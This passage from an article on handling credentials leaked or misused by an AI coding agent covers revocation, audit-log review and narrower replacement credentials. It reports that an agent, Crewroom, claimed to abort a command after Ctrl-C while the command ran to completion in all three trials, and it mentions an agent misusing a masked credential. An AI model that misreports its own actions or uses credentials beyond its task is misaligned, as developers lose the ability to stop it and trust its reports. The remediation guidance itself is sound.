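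The service's records are the best evidence of whether anyone used the credential. For a GitHub token, GitHub recommends searching the audit log for every event associated with it and using code search to look for copies in other repositories. Giving the agent its own token makes its requests easy to distinguish from the developer's.

If the agent misused a masked credential without leaking it, the developer should stop the session, review how the credential was used and reduce the credential's permissions. Revoking it is still sensible if the cause is unclear.

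### Whether to revoke or investigate first

Soldani recommends stopping the task and then revoking or replacing the credential before doing anything else. The developer should confirm that the task has stopped. In Joshi's tests, Crewroom reported aborting a command after the user pressed Ctrl-C, but the command ran to completion in all three trials.

GitGuardian gives a different order. In its eight-step list, replacing the secret is the sixth step, after finding out what the secret gives access to, checking logs for unauthorised use and working out what the replacement will break.

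Whether to revoke a credential before replacing it depends on what revoking it would interrupt. Revoking the developer's GitHub token interrupts one person for a few minutes, so there is little reason to wait. Changing the production database password without updating the application would take the shop offline, so the developer can create a second database account, switch the application to it and then disable the old one. If an attacker is already using the password, a short outage is usually better than continued access. GitHub advises treating a suspected threat as real unless the team can quickly rule it out, and leaving the full investigation until after containment.

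Anyone who has the value of a GitHub personal access token or OAuth app token can revoke it through GitHub's API, without being an administrator. The developer should revoke the token from an ordinary terminal, since pasting it into the agent's session would create another copy.

| Credential | How to end the old one | Where to look for misuse | Narrower replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub token | Revoke it through the API | The audit log and each repository's activity view | A token for one repository, with an expiry date |
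| npm token | Revoke it in the npm account | Package versions published since the exposure | A read-only token |
| AWS key pair | Deactivate it, then delete it | CloudTrail, AWS's record of account activity | Temporary keys for a role with few permissions |
| SSH private key | Remove the matching public key from GitHub and every server | Server login records | A deploy key for one repository |
| Database password | Change it and close open connections | Database connection logs | An account with only the permissions the application needs |

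### Cleaning up and issuing the new credential

Before deleting anything, the developer should save the transcript, log entry or commit that contains the secret, and restrict access to the saved copy. Soldani points out that the developer needs this evidence to work out how far the exposure went. The developer should then remove the secret from ordinary files and logs, and from the repository's history if somebody committed it.

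Revoking a stolen token doesn't undo what the thief did with it. GitHub advises checking for new deploy keys, webhooks, automation files and authorised apps, any of which could let an attacker back in. If a malicious package caused the exposure, the developer also has to remove it and reinstall the project's dependencies from trusted sources, or the package's install script could steal the new token.

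GitHub's remediation checklist includes updating every system that used the old secret and testing that each one works with the new secret. The developer should update the agent's machine last, after correcting the rule that failed. To test the correction, the developer puts a canary where the original credential was and repeats the action that exposed it. The new credential should go onto the machine only if that test passes.
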